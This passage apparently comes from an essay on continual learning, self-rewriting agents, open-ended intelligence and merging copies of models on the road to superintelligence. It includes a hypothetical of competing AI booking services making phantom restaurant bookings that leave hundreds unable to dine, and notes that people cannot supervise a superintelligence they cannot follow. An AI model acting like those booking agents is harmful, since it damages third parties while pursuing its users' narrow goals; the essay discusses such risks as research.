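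One of their examples is Cursor Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers use programmers' reactions to train a new version every two hours or so. A model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These figures show that feedback from real users helped, but not how much of the gain came from updating so often. A single round of training on the same kind of feedback might have achieved much of it.

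Most large language models stop learning when their developers finish training them and freeze their parameters. The developers then release a new model some months later. *From AGI to ASI* lists the lack of continual learning among the clear limitations of current models.

### Whether a learner has stopped

It is hard to define when a learner has stopped learning. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent as a single fixed function from everything that has happened so far to what it does next. This description includes agents that learn, because a rule like "do whatever has worked best so far" stays the same even when the behaviour it produces changes.

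Abel and colleagues first choose a set of simpler behaviours, which they call a *basis*. They describe such an agent as learning when it switches between these behaviours in response to experience. The agent has stopped learning if it eventually settles on one of them for good, and is a continual learner if it never does.

The answer depends on the basis. If the basis contains only "always umbrellas" and "always sunglasses", a shopkeeper who puts umbrellas in the window on wet days and sunglasses on dry ones counts as a continual learner, because he never stops switching between the two. If it also contains "umbrellas when wet, sunglasses when dry", he no longer counts as one, because he settled on that rule on his first morning. Abel and colleagues prove more generally that, in nearly every case, choosing a different basis can turn a continual-learning problem into an ordinary one.

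They reply that engineers don't choose the basis arbitrarily. For a neural network, the natural basis is the set of all possible values of its parameters, and the network is learning as long as those values keep changing. This convention is sensible, but it oddly implies that a language model with frozen parameters finished learning before its release, even if it keeps a notebook that might let it become more capable for years.

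Abel and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which an agent explored a grid that switched at random between ten layouts of walls and rewards, about once every thousand steps. A learner that always gave new experience the same weight earned more reward than one that gradually stopped updating. But an agent with enough memory could learn all ten layouts. It would then have nothing left to learn, even though it would keep adapting its behaviour to whichever layout it recognised. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (2023) similarly objects to the definition because an agent can switch forever between a limited set of behaviours without producing anything new.

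### Systems that rewrite their own learning methods

Method and knowledge are harder to separate clearly when a system can edit its own method. The coding agent in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) rewrites its own code. The system tests the new versions and keeps those that still work as starting points for further versions. The agent can't edit the outer process that chooses which versions to develop further.

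Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, identify another fixed part, a handwritten step that sets what the agent should improve. A second system could improve that step, but it would have a fixed part of its own, as would every further system added to improve the last. Zhang and colleagues instead combine the code that does the task and the code that makes the improvements into one program that can edit all of itself.

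Without being told to, the program gave itself a persistent memory and a way to track its performance. Zhang and colleagues then took versions that had developed on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, and moved them to grading olympiad mathematics. The improvement methods still produced better graders, but the old task skills contributed almost nothing.

This system learned to keep records of what worked, and doing so is now part of how it learns. So the boundary between method and knowledge can move. But something always stays fixed, which in the main experiments included the underlying language model, the tests, and the rule for choosing which versions to build on. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

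Even if a system could edit all of those parts, it would still run on a fixed interpreter for its programming language. By Abel and colleagues' definition, the whole system, including every future rewrite, is a single unchanging function. This preserves the separation only trivially, because nobody would call "run this program" a finished way of learning. It's more useful to call a learning method complete when no change to it would improve the learner's performance on its hardware. Even then, the best method may depend on what the learner already knows, just as a beginner in Russian needs drills while an advanced student does better with novels.

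Human history is the best evidence that knowledge can keep growing under a nearly fixed method, because people went from stone axes to quantum theory with much the same brains as their distant ancestors. *From AGI to ASI* observes that human genetic evolution is slow, so our recent gains in ability came mostly from culture, such as textbooks and tools, and from the division of labour.

### Intelligence as a process

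Some writers think that asking when intelligence is finished misunderstands what it is. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, object that Legg and Hutter's definition starts with an agent, an environment and a goal already in place. Real agents don't appear ready-made. A baby learning to talk doesn't begin with a well-defined problem, and evolution produced excellent solutions to problems that nobody had stated. Weinbaum and Veitas therefore identify intelligence with the process by which agents, their boundaries and their goals form. They call this process "individuation", a term from the philosopher Gilbert Simondon.

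On this view, intelligence has no final state. It is a process that continues as long as a system contains unresolved tensions. Complete stability is "merely an idealization", they write, because it would require a system that either doesn't interact with its surroundings or isn't distinct from them.

Their criticism of ready-made goals is fair, but the argument that stability is impossible is incomplete. A refrigerator exchanges heat and electricity with its surroundings for twenty years without developing into anything else. Interaction with the world makes change possible, but we need a further reason to think a mind will keep changing in ways that matter. Their concept of intelligence is also so broad that galaxies and rivers have a limited form of it, so it doesn't help much in comparing machines.

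### Surprises that make sense in retrospect

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give endless invention a more exact definition. A system produces a series of *artifacts*, which could be scientific papers, aircraft designs or ways of playing Go. An observer studies them in order and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

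- *Novelty*: for any t and any later T, there is an even later T′ for which the expected ℓ(t, T′) is greater than the expected ℓ(t, T). If the observer stops studying, still harder artifacts always lie ahead.
- *Learnability*: for any artifact T, the expected error gets smaller as the observer sees more of the artifacts that come before it.

The invented errors in this table meet both conditions. They rise along each row and fall down each column.

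| Papers read so far | Error on paper 4 | Error on paper 5 | Error on paper 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A television showing random noise fails the test because once the observer has learned the overall pattern of the noise, there is nothing more to learn. A television that keeps jumping to unrelated channels also fails, because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

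Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. Someone who already knew perfect play in Go would find nothing new in the successive versions of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game program. An expert can learn from them for a long time. An average player eventually finds the program's style too strange to learn from, and from then on the program isn't open-ended for that player, although it may still be improving. Open-endedness also depends on the observer's memory. A person who reads ever harder encyclopedia articles will eventually forget the early ones, and someone who has forgotten what a derivative is will struggle with an article on the chain rule.

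If people could no longer follow a superintelligence, it would stop being open-ended for them, even though it might still be learning. They could still tell it apart from a mind with nothing new to offer, whose output would be predictable. They would find it harder to tell deep work from nonsense, except where they could check the results, for example by seeing whether a new medicine cured anyone. Because people can't supervise what they don't understand, Hughes and colleagues treat this mainly as a safety problem. They want systems that teach their human observers as they go.

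The definition also allows a system to be its own observer, like a person who has a series of insights that each build on the last. This version comes closest to addressing whether a mind has anything left to learn. By this standard, a mind has more to learn as long as it can still surprise itself in ways that further study would have made less surprising.

Even then, whether a mind runs out of things to learn depends on its computing power. Suppose a program with no outside input prints an endless series of theorems. An ideal predictor like AIXI's would eventually work out the program and could then predict almost all of its output. A physical mind might never stop being surprised by the theorems, because it couldn't do the calculations fast enough.

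Hughes and colleagues claim that any superhuman intelligence must be open-ended. They reason that people gain knowledge and technology through open-ended invention, so a machine that no human can match must be able to do this too. This shows that a superintelligence must be very inventive, but not that it could keep inventing forever. People have been inventing for only a limited time, and a machine could far outdo them and then run out of ideas. One of the paper's own examples, a DeepMind agent that learned tasks in a simulated 3D world, kept showing observers new abilities for about a month of training before the novelty levelled off.

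### A world that learns back

A mind's knowledge may also never be complete because other learners adapt to what it does. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, imagine three AI booking services competing for restaurant tables in San Francisco. The services learn to make phantom bookings to guarantee their own users a seat. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and prices rise to match the apparent demand. On Friday night, fully booked restaurants have empty tables and hundreds of people can't get dinner, although every system has done exactly what its designers asked.

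Trivedi and colleagues call a system *solipsistic* if its developers assume the world won't react to it. The extreme case is a superintelligence that could predict everything except how others would respond to its own release. The more aggressively it exploited a pattern in people's behaviour, the faster they would change that behaviour and make its knowledge out of date. Its performance would depend on how the whole group of people and machines adapted to one another, so nobody could determine it by examining the system alone.

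*From AGI to ASI* replies that the Legg–Hutter score already covers changing environments, including those that call for cooperation, so an agent that maximised it wouldn't be solipsistic in principle. This is true of the definition, as long as a computer could simulate the other agents. But the paper accepts that avoiding solipsistic systems is an important practical problem, because developers mostly test AI on fixed tasks that don't react to what it does.

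Learning among other learners can end. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses at random, with equal odds for each option, can't lose on average and has nothing more to learn against an equally good opponent. Ordinary people have habits the player can learn to exploit, until they notice and change them. An economy is less likely than a game to reach a point where learning stops, because people and machines keep inventing new products and changing the rules.

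### Millions of copies

The machine that would need 190 years to learn a thousand jobs could learn them much faster by copying itself. Patel suggested to Sutskever that copies of one model could each learn a different job and then combine what they had learned, which people can't do because they can't merge their minds. The result would in effect be superintelligent, even if no copy ever improved its own software. Sutskever replied that he thinks very rapid economic growth is possible, but that its speed is hard to predict because the world is big and different parts of it move at different speeds.

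*From AGI to ASI* describes several ways for copies to share what they learn. They can exchange notes or recordings, or one copy can pass on its entire memory. Copies with the same design can also share the learning signal. Each copy works out how its experience should change its parameters, and then every copy applies the average of those changes. Copies that do this after every step are in effect a single learner that gathers experience in many places at once.

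Merging is harder after the copies have learned separately for a long time. If one copy has learned to drive on the left in London and another on the right in Paris, averaging the two habits would put the car in the middle of the road. The merged driver has to learn when each habit applies, which neither copy needed to know. Watching recordings of an expert's decisions also doesn't always teach a learner to make its own, since the expert may have acted on something the recording doesn't show.

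It's unclear whether such a group of copies is one mind. If the copies pool their knowledge every night, the copy in the hospital knows things at five in the afternoon that the copy in the law firm won't know until morning. They are more unified than the staff of any company but less so than a single brain. Bostrom's early definition, which excluded companies, could include or exclude the group, depending on how quickly and completely the copies share what they learn.

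Whether anything superintelligent exists can depend on whether we count copies of a system separately or as a group. If each of a thousand copies has mastered one job and they haven't merged, no copy exceeds people in more than a small part of the economy, but the group may exceed them in all of it. An employer or a government would care more about the group's abilities, while someone asking whether any mind has those abilities would need to know whether one copy can use what another has learned.

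Merging also has a drawback. The five independent experts in the earlier example solved far more problems together than any of them could alone, but five identical copies that get stuck in the same places would solve no more than one. *From AGI to ASI* leaves open how much a group of similar models gains from working together. A group that shared everything might therefore learn more slowly than one whose members kept some of their differences. If the world is too big for any one copy to represent, they couldn't share everything anyway, and the group would always know things that no single copy did.
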